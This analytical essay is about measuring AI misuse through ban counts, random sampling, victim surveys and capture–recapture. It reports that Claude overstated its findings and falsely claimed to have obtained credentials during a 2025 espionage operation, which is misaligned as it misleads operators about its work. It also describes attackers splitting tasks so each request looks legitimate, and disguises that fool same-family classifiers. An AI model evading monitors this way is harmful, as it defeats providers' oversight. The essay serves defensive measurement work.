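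An account can belong to a harmful group without having been used for anything harmful, as the drone developers' case shows. A provider that bans all nine accounts reports nine bans, but only one account contained misuse. The reseller's account presents the opposite problem, because one ban would cut off a dozen customers with different purposes. Anthropic doesn't claim that the virus researcher among them intended harm.

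Stolen access keys make accounts even less reliable as a unit for counting misuse. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties and media in spring 2026 spent a month working only with keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the misuse was mixed in with those customers' legitimate requests.

Linking accounts can raise or lower the published count even if the amount of misuse stays the same. Suppose a provider bans 100 accounts a month, then starts tracing links between them and other accounts. If its staff find another 400 through those 100 and ban them too, bans rise fivefold. If staff find that the 100 belong to 20 groups, and the provider starts reporting groups instead of accounts, its count falls by 80 percent.

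Anthropic's approach to companies that copy Claude probably raises its ban count. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them instead of banning them one at a time. A single successful investigation can add thousands of bans.

Operations can also be divided in more than one way. Anthropic gave one case number to 16 accounts run by two Iranian surveillance units, which used different methods but fed the same central system. A reader could reasonably count 16 accounts, two units or one case. Alibaba's accounts are even harder to assign, because some also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

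### The espionage operation of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks, and it believes the group worked for the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published that November, describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

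According to Anthropic, the individual tasks "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

A reader could have learned almost nothing about the group from a count of bans. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts the group used, but even 1,000 would have been only 0.07 percent of the 1.45 million it banned in that half-year. The total would also have been the same if those accounts had belonged to spammers.

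Anthropic has not published how many of the group's requests its classifiers flagged before it began to investigate, and the number could have been small or large depending on the filter. At its peak, the group was making thousands of requests. If a filter had flagged 2 percent of 4,000 requests, the operation would have produced 80 flags, as many as the 100 smaller operations in the earlier example combined. It would have produced none if every request had passed as routine security work.

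Counting the group's techniques would not have singled it out either. Guru and colleagues gave the group their maximum risk score and recorded 30 techniques. Many medium-risk actors used a similar number, and several low-risk ones used more. Across all 832 accounts in the study, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. Guru and colleagues think the operation stood out because its software let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human help.

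The risk score is Anthropic's own judgement, and it reflects damage that investigators could assess only after piecing the operation together. The score is therefore weak evidence that a provider could have recognised the danger early.

The number of requests could also have made the group seem more successful than it was, since thousands of requests produced only a few confirmed break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords or other credentials that did not work.

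### Cash deposits below the reporting limit

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some people break a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a report. The legal term for this is structuring.

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* allows up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender structures transactions while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The offence depends on purpose, as misuse does. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual US regulators use to examine banks, structuring can involve any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, if the aim is to evade the report.

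Banks respond by adding transactions together. If a bank knows that one person has deposited $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon, it must report them as a single deposit of $11,000. This rule covers only one business day, so longer patterns require judgement. The manual gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume that this is structuring, but it may need to review the account's history and what it knows about the customer. If it finds the activity suspicious, it can file a separate kind of report. Structuring is one of the suspected crimes that banks most often list in those reports.

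Neither kind of report measures how much money laundering takes place. A busy restaurant could generate hundreds of large-cash reports a year from legitimate sales, while a drug dealer who successfully splits up the cash generates none. Suspicion reports are more closely tied to laundering, but defensive filing inflates their number.

Both counts also miss money that never arrives as a recognisable cash deposit. FFIEC mentions cash smuggled out of the country and cash mixed into the takings of a legitimate business. Some people use cash to buy money orders elsewhere, in amounts too small to report, and deposit those. The bank may notice only later signs, such as money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting. When someone spreads deposits over five banks, each bank sees only the deposits made there.

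A bank that knows who made two deposits can add up the amounts, but an AI provider that receives two requests for computer code has a harder task, because it has to understand what the finished program would do. A ban on splitting itself would also make little sense for AI, because programmers routinely break work into small pieces and nearly everyone it caught would be doing ordinary work.

### What providers disclose about monitoring across sessions

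Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that examining requests one at a time is not enough. Anthropic says its 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos is meant to reveal misuse such as state espionage and data extortion. It has since extended the rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026.

The threat report shows a limit of that rule. Apart from one case of copying, none of its cases involved Fable or Mythos. The people in the other cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover, so customers with zero retention usually leave no history there for anyone to search. (Fable's absence is weak evidence that its safeguards work, since the public first got the model in June and the report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026.)

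OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its existing safety systems for customers with zero retention evaluate each interaction separately. For those customers, OpenAI's figures would be closer to the 2 percent in the earlier example than to the 55 percent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company was testing a replacement that looks for patterns across related interactions, and planned to roll it out more widely in September. If the new system detects more misuse, OpenAI's interventions could rise even if misuse did not.

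Anthropic has published at least one count of projects instead of accounts. Its staff searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for both peaceful and harmful use. This gives more information about what people were doing than a number of bans would, but Anthropic chose the group because it was worried about it, so the count can't show how common such work is among all customers.

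Neither company publishes the figures needed to estimate the number of operations from the number of banned accounts, such as how many groups those accounts formed or how many bans came from tracing links between accounts rather than from a filter.

Anthropic's planned system for customers who hold their own data will analyse a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether the system will also compare traffic from different customers. If it doesn't, someone using credentials stolen from five companies could look like a minor problem to each company's security team.

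## Estimating prevalence from random samples

To estimate how much fraud they miss, authorities draw records at random, examine each one far more closely than usual, and apply the result to the whole population. Investigators usually start from an account that already looks suspicious, but a random sample is as likely to include a fraud that has never raised an alarm as one that has raised many.

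### Benefit claims and medical bills

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to about 24 million people. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), its latest estimates are based mainly on reviews of 13,043 claims for six benefits, about 0.05 percent of those being paid. A reviewer first gathers the government's records on a claim, then interviews the claimant, usually by phone, using a detailed set of questions. If the reviewer suspects fraud, a trained investigator takes over.

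DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates from these reviews that overpayments made up 3.2 percent of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion. Fraud accounts for 2.2 percentage points of this, and mistakes by claimants and officials account for the rest. The rate ranges from 0.2 percent for the State Pension to 8.5 percent for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The total rose from £9.4 billion a year earlier because spending grew, while the rate fell slightly from 3.3 percent. DWP therefore advises readers to compare rates. Anthropic's ban count is a total, like the £9.9 billion, but has no accompanying rate.

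DWP also warns against comparing these estimates with its counts of investigations or convictions, because investigators only see cases that someone has selected. Reviewers can also classify an overpayment as fraud if they suspect intent, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The fraud estimate includes some cases in which fraud is only assumed. If a claimant doesn't engage with the review, DWP stops the payments and generally counts the case as fraud. It recently began removing cases in which people claimed Universal Credit again and produced the missing evidence, which cut the previous year's fraud estimate by £130 million.

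Definitions can matter even more. DWP's headline overpayment rate for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, is 2.3 percent of spending. That excludes another 3.6 percent overpaid to people whose condition had improved but who could not reasonably be expected to know they should report it. An AI provider would similarly have to decide whether to count users who broke a rule without realising it, or whose purpose stayed unclear.

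Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses a larger sample but checks it less directly. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, samples about 37,500 claims a year from the traditional programme, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. An independent contractor requests the medical records and checks whether each claim met Medicare's rules. If the doctor or hospital sends no records, the claim counts as improper.

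CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts improper payments at 6.55 percent, or $28.83 billion, for fiscal year 2025, based on claims from July 2023 to June 2024. The rate was 24 percent for medical equipment and 3 percent for hospital inpatient stays, although inpatient errors cost twice as much.

CMS repeatedly points out that none of these figures is a fraud rate. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that for most improper payments across CMS programmes, the reviewer had too little documentation to decide whether the payment was proper. A payment can count as an error because a hospital lost a form, and the review may miss a clinic that forged complete records for a visit that never happened. Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard researcher on health care fraud, has criticised such audits for checking paperwork without asking patients whether they received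 the treatment.

### Random tax audits

The IRS, the US tax authority, audits a stratified random sample of individual tax returns, dividing returns into groups and sampling some groups more heavily. The first round of the current programme covered about 46,000 returns between 2001 and 2004 and oversampled high-income returns, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*.

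The IRS uses these audits, along with other data, to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax owed and the tax paid on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, puts the latest full estimate at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or about 15 percent of the tax owed. The IRS published that estimate in 2022, six years after the period ended, because auditors first had to select and finish the audits.

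There is a newer figure of $696 billion for 2022. However, Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, explains that the IRS produced it by adjusting the audits from 2014 to 2016 to reflect later filings. If people had become more or less honest about the same kinds of income since 2016, the figure would largely fail to show it. An update due in autumn 2025 was still missing in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. (The $606 billion is what remains after expected late payments and enforcement.)

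The tax gap includes honest mistakes, and the IRS lacks the data to separate them clearly from deliberate evasion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) tries to estimate fraud separately, using simulations based on known cases, the tax gap and the hidden economy, and arrives at a range of $116 billion to $304 billion a year. So even an authority that can demand bank statements is quite unsure how much of what it finds is deliberate. Misuse is also defined by purpose, so an AI provider with only a chat log should expect a wide range too.

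### Prevalence on social media

Facebook, now part of Meta, adopted a similar approach in 2018. It draws a sample of content views, and reviewers judge whether the content in each view broke the rules. Meta calls the share of views with rule-breaking content "prevalence". Its first estimate for hate speech, covering the third quarter of 2020, was 0.10 to 0.11 percent, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. For rarer material such as terrorist propaganda, reviewers found too few cases to estimate a rate, so Meta published only an upper limit, which was at one point 0.05 percent.

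YouTube calls its prevalence estimate the violative view rate. Reviewers check a sample of viewed videos, including videos that no filter has flagged. YouTube first published the rate in 2021. It was 0.16 to 0.18 percent of views for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70 percent lower than in the same quarter of 2017. YouTube warned that tightening a rule could temporarily raise the rate, because videos it used to allow would then count as violations.

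Facebook asked outside academics to assess its metrics. The Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group, led by researchers at Yale Law School and including criminologists, reported in May 2019 that the metrics were reasonable. It also asked Facebook to publish how accurate its enforcement was and how often users disagreed with its decisions. Without the accuracy figures, readers can't tell how much of a reported prevalence of 0.1 percent comes from reviewers' mistakes.

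Meta also publishes a proactive rate, which is the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. Readers easily confuse this with the share of abuse it catches. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 5,000 of them, 4,850 through its own systems and 150 after complaints. Its proactive rate is 97 percent even though it removed only 5 percent of the hateful posts, because the rate leaves out the 95,000 posts it did not remove.

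These numbers are close to Facebook's. In 2021 former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents in which staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. Facebook was then reporting a proactive rate of about 97 percent, and both figures can be correct. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, replied that prevalence was the better measure, and that it had fallen by almost half to 0.05 percent of views. That figure can be correct too, because Facebook shows suspect posts to fewer people, so it could leave most hate speech up and still reduce how often people saw it.

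A proactive rate would be even less informative for a chatbot. People who misuse it won't report their own conversations, so the provider itself would find nearly all the known cases. Its proactive rate would be near 100 percent whether it caught most misuse or hardly any.

Sampled prevalence can also move in the opposite direction to enforcement, so fewer removals don't necessarily mean less harmful content. In early 2025, Meta loosened its rules and reduced automated enforcement to make fewer mistakes. Removals dropped sharply, while the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent.

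### How many sessions to read

The precision of a sample depends mainly on how many bad cases it contains, and very little on what share of the population it covers. DWP found overpayments in 21 percent of the 3,998 Universal Credit claims it reviewed, which is about 840 cases. If an AI provider read 4,000 random sessions and one session in 1,000 was misuse, it could expect to find four cases. If it did find four, the 95 percent confidence interval for prevalence would run from about 0.03 to 0.26 percent. The provider would have to read about 96,000 sessions to estimate prevalence to within a fifth of its true value.

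A smaller sample will often contain no misuse at all. If the prevalence is *p*, the chance that *n* random sessions are all legitimate is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the upper 95 percent bound after a review that finds nothing:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If reviewers find no misuse in a random sample of n sessions, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its prevalence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 reviews with no cases, the bound is 0.1 percent. On a service with 100 million sessions a month, that would still allow up to 100,000 cases of misuse a month.

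A provider can get a better estimate by using its filter's results. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the filter flagged 10,790 and caught 800 of the 1,000 misuse sessions. The other 200 are among the 989,210 unflagged sessions. Reviewing 1,000 of the flagged sessions gives a good estimate of the 800, but the 200 are harder to estimate.

Suppose staff read 3,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random. They will find 0.6 cases on average, with a 55 percent chance of finding none. If they find none, they still cannot rule out about 990 missed cases (0.1 percent of 989,210), so the filter could be catching anywhere from 45 percent to all of the misuse. If they find one, the estimate is about 330 missed cases, with an interval from 8 to more than 1,800.

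Staff are more likely to find misuse if they review more of the sessions that scored close to the filter's threshold. In the next table, the provider groups sessions by filter score and reviews 4,000 in all. Each confirmed case is given a weight of one divided by its chance of being selected for review (an inverse-probability weight), which is the number of sessions it represents. The sum of these weights estimates the total number of sessions involving misuse.

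| Filter score | Sessions | Real misuse | Reviewed | Weight | Typical number found | Estimated misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,790 | 800 | 1,000 | 10.79 | 74 | 798 |
| Just below threshold | 40,000 | 160 | 2,000 | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Low | 949,210 | 40 | 1,000 | 949 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | | 82 | 958 |

The estimate of 958 is close to the true 1,000. Without the weights, the provider would divide 82 by 4,000 and conclude that 2 percent of sessions were misuse, which is about 20 times the true rate. The eight cases just below the threshold also show that the filter misses some misuse, which the simple sample of 3,000 would often fail to show.

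The drawback is in the bottom group, where finding nothing in 1,000 sessions is still consistent with about 2,800 missed cases. In roughly one audit in 24, the sample will include one of the 40 low-scoring cases, which will raise the estimate by about 950. Weighting gives the right estimate on average over many audits, but a provider that runs only one may get an estimate that is well off.

The better design depends on how much the provider trusts its scores. If misuse that slips through usually scores just under the threshold, stratifying greatly reduces how much reviewers have to read. But if the most skilled misusers disguise their requests well enough to score as low as harmless ones, stratifying moves reviewers away from those people. The only protection against this is to keep a reasonably large sample from the bottom group. Pinterest also samples more heavily where a model predicts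 violations and corrects for this with weights, as Dobi and colleagues describe.

### Estimates from AI companies

OpenAI's best-known estimates of this kind concern mental health rather than misuse, but the measurement problem is the same because both kinds of conversation are rare and hard to judge. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to around 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

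As with misuse, the estimate depends on whether one counts messages or users. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01 percent of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them. OpenAI cautioned that with events this rare, small differences in method could change the figures significantly, and it gave neither a sample size nor a margin of error. The clinicians it hired to grade the model's replies to such conversations agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Grading replies is a different task from spotting the signs, but the agreement rate gives some idea of how much careful experts can disagree.

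In the Anthropic paper *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI classifiers on about 1.5 million Claude conversations to estimate how often the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300, or more than 1,100 conversations. The sampling error is therefore only about 6 percent either way, but classifier mistakes could easily cause a larger error.

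The clearest sample-based estimate of harmful AI output comes from an outside campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In January 2026 it examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that the chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised images of people, and that around 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

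The researchers looked at the images but not the requests behind them, so they couldn't establish how many showed a real person who had not consented. Still, a count of Grok's blocked requests would have included none of these images, because Grok had produced them all. The researchers could draw their sample only because the images were public, unlike private chats.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's transparency pages contain no comparable estimate for misuse of ChatGPT or Claude in general. However, both companies have estimated how often rare events on other subjects occur across a large number of conversations.

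### Privacy and automated reviewers

If misuse is as rare as one session in 1,000, a provider that reads 3,000 random sessions will read about 2,997 that involve no misuse. Some of them will contain medical worries, legal trouble or a company's unreleased plans. Reviewing only flagged sessions intrudes on fewer people's privacy and gives the provider a reason to read each one. The provider could reduce the intrusion by removing names first or limiting who can see the text, but removing details can also remove evidence of the user's purpose.

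Automated reviewers can reduce the need for people to read users' conversations. In a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI and academic economists used classifiers to label about 1.1 million conversations, and no researcher read the messages. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, summarises conversations and groups the summaries, and staff see only the groups. When Anthropic compared these groups with the results of its existing safety classifiers, it found that the classifiers sometimes failed to flag harmful material in translation requests.

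Clio also protects privacy by discarding groups that are too small, because a description of three people might identify them. Common uses are unaffected, but if only three people attempt a kind of misuse, Clio discards the cases that a provider is looking for.

Automated review makes very large samples practical, but the reviewer's mistakes then become the main source of error in the estimate. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 300,000 of the unflagged sessions in the example, which contain about 61 cases of misuse. It recognises 80 percent of them, or 49, and misidentifies one legitimate session in 1,000 as misuse, or 300. Treating all 349 as misuse would give an estimate of about 1,150 missed cases instead of 200.

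If staff then read just those 349 sessions and correctly reject the 300, the estimate becomes about 160. This is far better than 3,000 human reviews could provide, and it intrudes on about a tenth as many users. The estimate is still too low because the AI reviewer missed a fifth of the cases. To measure that fifth, staff would have to read a random sample of the sessions it passed, where misuse is even rarer.

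Human reviewers also mistake legitimate sessions for misuse. If they do this with one legitimate session in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions will produce about three false cases, which alone will add nearly 1,000 sessions to the estimate of missed misuse. Having a second reviewer check every suspected case takes little work, since there are so few. Agreement between the two reviewers is weaker evidence if both are AI models from the same family as the filter. For example, a disguise that fools one of Anthropic's Claude-based classifiers may well fool a Claude-based reviewer too.

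### What the reviewers miss

Random sampling puts hidden cases in front of reviewers, but the reviewers still have to recognise them. Until a few years ago, staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checked only official records when they reviewed the State Pension. When they began to contact pensioners as well, they found kinds of error that the old reviews could not have revealed. DWP tells readers not to compare the estimates from before and after the change.

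The IRS assumes that its examiners miss about half of the misreported tax they are looking for. GAO reports that random audits of individuals' returns pointed to $145 billion a year in tax on misreported income or other items. The IRS raises this to $278 billion with detection controlled estimation, Feinstein's method of comparing examiners. The extra $133 billion is tax that no examiner in the sample found. GAO criticised the IRS for not studying why its examiners miss so much, and reports that by July 2025 the IRS was working with an outside group on a new method.

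This kind of adjustment can correct for careless examiners, but it struggles with evasion that even the best examiners rarely find. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) argued in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* that random audits miss most sophisticated evasion, particularly through offshore accounts and businesses whose profits pass directly to their owners. They had evidence from later enforcement campaigns that exposed evasion the audits had missed. After correcting for this, they estimated that unreported income rises from 7 percent of true income in the bottom half of the population to more than 20 percent in the top 1 percent, including 6 percentage points from sophisticated evasion that audits had not detected.

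They attribute this to the fixed cost of hiding money well, such as the fees for an offshore structure. That cost is worth paying if someone has a large income to conceal and a fairly high chance of being audited. The people the IRS watches most closely therefore have the most reason to hide income in ways its auditors can't detect.

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter disputed how much evasion *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* attributed to people with the highest incomes. Reck, Risch and Zucman, three of the paper's five authors, responded by standing by its main finding that random audits, in their existing form, substantially understate evasion in that group. A later abstract of the paper limits the claim to the audit methods of 2006 to 2013, and Guyton and colleagues' December 2025 version applies it to "recent" random audit data. The dispute over the size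 of the correction matters a good deal for estimates of inequality, but less for the narrower point that auditors overlooked offshore accounts, because later enforcement uncovered some of them.

Reviewers of AI chat logs are probably in a worse position than tax examiners, because they almost never have outside records to check. Johnson notes that Americans report 99 percent of their wages accurately, because employers send the IRS the same figures, but misreport about 55 percent of income for which the agency has little or no outside information. If a user says that she is testing her own company's network, the log may contain nothing to contradict her. DWP can phone a claimant and stop the payments if nobody answers, but a fraudster questioned by an AI provider can open another account.

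Sampling whole accounts at random and reading weeks of their history would help reviewers detect projects like the Moscow procurement manager's, in which each request looked routine on its own. It would help less with a group that spreads its work over several providers. Once reviewers have removed false positives, a random sample therefore usually gives a lower bound on misuse, as a count of bans does. The sample's bound should be much closer to the true figure, because it includes cases that the filter missed but a careful reader could recognise.

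## Victim surveys and overlapping lists

A victim of AI misuse may know about the harm even if no filter flagged the conversation behind it, so surveys of victims can find misuse that providers missed. When there is no victim who could answer a survey, investigators can compare two lists of known offenders and use the overlap to estimate how many offenders are on neither list.

### Asking victims

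Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask people aged 16 and over which crimes they have experienced in the past 12 months, including crimes they did not report to the police. The Office for National Statistics publishes the results in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) alongside the number of cases that reached the authorities.

| Year to June 2026 | Incidents estimated from the survey | Reported directly to Report Fraud | Incidents per report |
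|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4.5 million | 348,944 | 13 |
| Computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses | 817,000 | 62,241 | 13 |

Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud as the national reporting service in December 2025. The ratio of 13 to 1 is only a rough guide to how many victims report, because the service also takes reports from businesses, which the survey leaves out. In earlier years of the survey, victims said they had reported fewer than one fraud in seven to the police or Action Fraud.

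Trends in the number of reports can be even more misleading than the number itself. In *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), ONS compares the year to March 2025 with the year before.

| Change over the year | Survey | Action Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | up 31% | down 4% |
| Computer misuse | down 32% | up 36% |

Anyone relying only on the reports would have got the direction wrong both times. The survey's sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. ONS calls the recorded series a poor indicator of trends because so many victims don't report. Trade bodies also send in reports. Those from UK Finance, which represents banks, rose by 79 percent in the year to June 2026, mainly because its members took part more.

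Changes in method can distort survey results too. The ONS estimates that the share of people who experienced domestic abuse rose from 7.8 to 9.6 percent in the year to March 2026, but thinks changes to the questionnaire probably affected the size of the increase.

The survey also leaves out crimes with no specific victim and people in care homes, student halls and prisons. A separate government survey of organisations found that 19 percent of businesses had been victims of at least one cybercrime in the past year.

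### When a few answers decide the result

Surveys are much less accurate for rare events. Suppose 10,000 people answer a question about something that happened to ten of them. If 1 percent of the others say yes by mistake or dishonestly, the survey will count about 110 cases instead of ten. Interviewing a million people wouldn't help, because the false answers would grow in proportion. When misuse is rare, false alarms inflate a filter's count in the same way.

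Estimates of money lost are even more easily distorted. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, consider a survey of 1,000 people used to estimate losses across a population of 200 million. Each dollar that a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so one person who claims $50,000 adds $10 billion. Because nobody can report a loss below zero, exaggerations can raise the total much more than understatements can lower it.

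In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, researchers threw out the answers of two people out of almost 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated loss, making it more than three times the published figure. One of the two had claimed a loss of $999,999 from the theft of intellectual property.

Victims may also be more willing than others to take part. If half of all victims answer a survey but only a tenth of everyone else does, a rare crime will seem about five times as common as it is.

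Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should place any faith in the cybercrime surveys they examined. That is fair for many estimates of total losses, but too harsh for a large survey that counts incidents, because one respondent can add only a few incidents to the count. In Britain, about 3 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss. In 70 percent of these the victim lost less than £250, which adds up to at most £525 million. In 1 percent the victim lost £10,000 or more, which adds up to at least £300 million. A survey that interviews few people from that 1 percent can still count frauds fairly well, but it can't measure the money lost.

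### Which victims would know

A survey of AI misuse needs victims who know that something happened to them and that AI was involved.

| Misuse | Would the victim know about the harm? | Would the victim know AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake | Often, once other people have seen it | Usually, since no such photograph exists |
| Scam | Usually, once the money is gone | Rarely |
| Break-in to a company's network | Sometimes, perhaps months later | Rarely |
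| Fake news site | Hardly ever | Hardly ever |
| Failed attempt to build a weapon | There is no victim | There is no victim |

Sexual deepfakes are therefore the form of misuse best suited to a survey. The American child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and about 6 percent said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Even if one respondent in 100 had falsely reported this, most of the 6 percent would remain. The figure leaves out people who never learned that an image existed. The Crime Survey's main estimates would be a poor substitute because they cover only people aged 16 and over and miss many of the schoolchildren who are targets.

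Scams are much harder to survey, because a victim can report the fraud but has to guess whether the offender used AI. In the year to March 2025, the victim had no contact with the offender in 79 percent of frauds. Someone whose card details are used in a shop abroad, for example, does not know whether the thief used a chatbot.

In a 2024 survey for the British bank Starling, 28 percent of adults, or roughly 14 million people, said that a scam using an AI-cloned voice had targeted them in the past year. Judging by the Crime Survey's figures, only about 340,000 frauds of any kind began with a phone call in the year to March 2025. The two surveys measure different things, since the Crime Survey doesn't normally count a call as a fraud if the person hangs up. Still, it is hard to believe that most of the 14 million could tell a cloned voice from an ordinary scammer's, so they were probably guessing.

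A victim survey counts harm, so it can't replace an estimate of how often people attempt misuse. Malware that never ran and a dangerous question that a model refused leave no victim to survey. But a survey can count harm whichever tool the offender used. It can include deepfakes made with a downloaded model, which any provider's figures and random samples of its logs would miss, as well as those made on a monitored service.

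### Estimating from two lists

Biologists have long estimated the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, putting them back, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, and it also works with lists of people.

Suppose one organisation has a list of 400 scam groups that use AI, another has a list of 150, and 30 groups are on both. The second list shows that the first organisation found 30 out of 150 groups, or 20 percent. If the 150 are typical, the first organisation found 20 percent of all groups. Its 400 are then a fifth of the total, which must be about 2,000. In general:

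estimated total = (number on the first list × number on the second list) ÷ number on both

| | On the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Not on the first list | 120 | 1,480 | 1,600 |
| Total | 150 | 1,850 | 2,000 |

The two organisations know of 520 groups between them, and the method estimates that there are another 1,480. When the overlap is small, the simple formula tends to come out slightly too high, and it fails completely if no group is on both lists. Chapman's correction deals with this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

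(401 × 151 ÷ 31) − 1 = 1,952

Even if everything else is right, chance alone gives this estimate a 95 percent interval of roughly 1,400 to 2,500, because it depends heavily on the 30.

The method also makes four assumptions, and each can fail in a way that matters for AI misuse.

**The population is closed**, meaning that no group joins or leaves between the two lists. Suppose there are 2,000 groups at any time, but half give up and new ones replace them before the second organisation starts looking. The overlap falls to about 15 and the estimate doubles to 4,000, although only 3,000 groups ever existed.

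**Matching is correct.** If ten of the 30 groups use different names on each service and investigators fail to match them, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 3,000. Wrongly treating two groups as one increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

**Every group is equally easy to catch.** Suppose half of the 2,000 groups are careless, and the organisations find 35 and 14 percent of them. The other half are careful, and only 5 and 1 percent are found. The lists still contain 400 and 150 groups, but now about 50 are on both, nearly all of them careless. The estimate is 1,200 instead of 2,000. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) proves that two lists give too low an estimate whenever some people are easier to catch than others on both. In one of its examples, an average of 20 percent of people appear on at least one list, and the estimate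 is five-ninths of the true number.

**The lists are independent.** Being on one list doesn't change a group's chance of being on the other. If one organisation tells the other about a group, the overlap grows and the estimate falls.

### Modern slavery in the UK

The best-known recent use of overlapping lists on a hidden crime is the British government's estimate of modern slavery. Victims may be under someone's control or too frightened to come forward, so an ordinary survey can't reach many of them. In 2013 the National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims through police forces, councils, charities, government bodies, the public and its own intelligence. Bernard Silverman, then the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, used the overlaps between these sources to estimate that the true number was between 10,000 and 13,000 (Silverman 2014, *Modern Slavery*). His estimate formed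 part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

With three or more lists, a statistician can drop the assumption that every pair is independent, an extension called multiple systems estimation. Silverman found, for example, that victims known to a council were more likely to also be known to the police or a charity, perhaps because these bodies refer cases to each other. Victims the public had reported were less likely to be on most of the other lists, perhaps because such reports often lack the details needed to match them. He described the findings as tentative.

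Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, concluded that the method was unsuitable for this purpose. Silverman and his co-workers had used the data to choose which links between lists to include, then calculated the margin of error as if they had known the right links from the start. When Whitehead and colleagues included all ten links between pairs of the five lists, the central estimate fell only from 11,313 to 11,233, but the 95 percent interval widened from about 9,900–13,100 to 6,200–20,800.

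They also objected that the model assumed no links among three or more lists, which the data couldn't reliably test. And they pointed to two Dutch estimates for 2014, 17,812 victims and 7,840, whose intervals were far apart.

Supporters of the method, including Silverman's co-author Kevin Bales, replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). In response, the critics acknowledged that the reply explained why richer countries need such estimates (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020). That need is real, but it doesn't affect whether the interval was too narrow.

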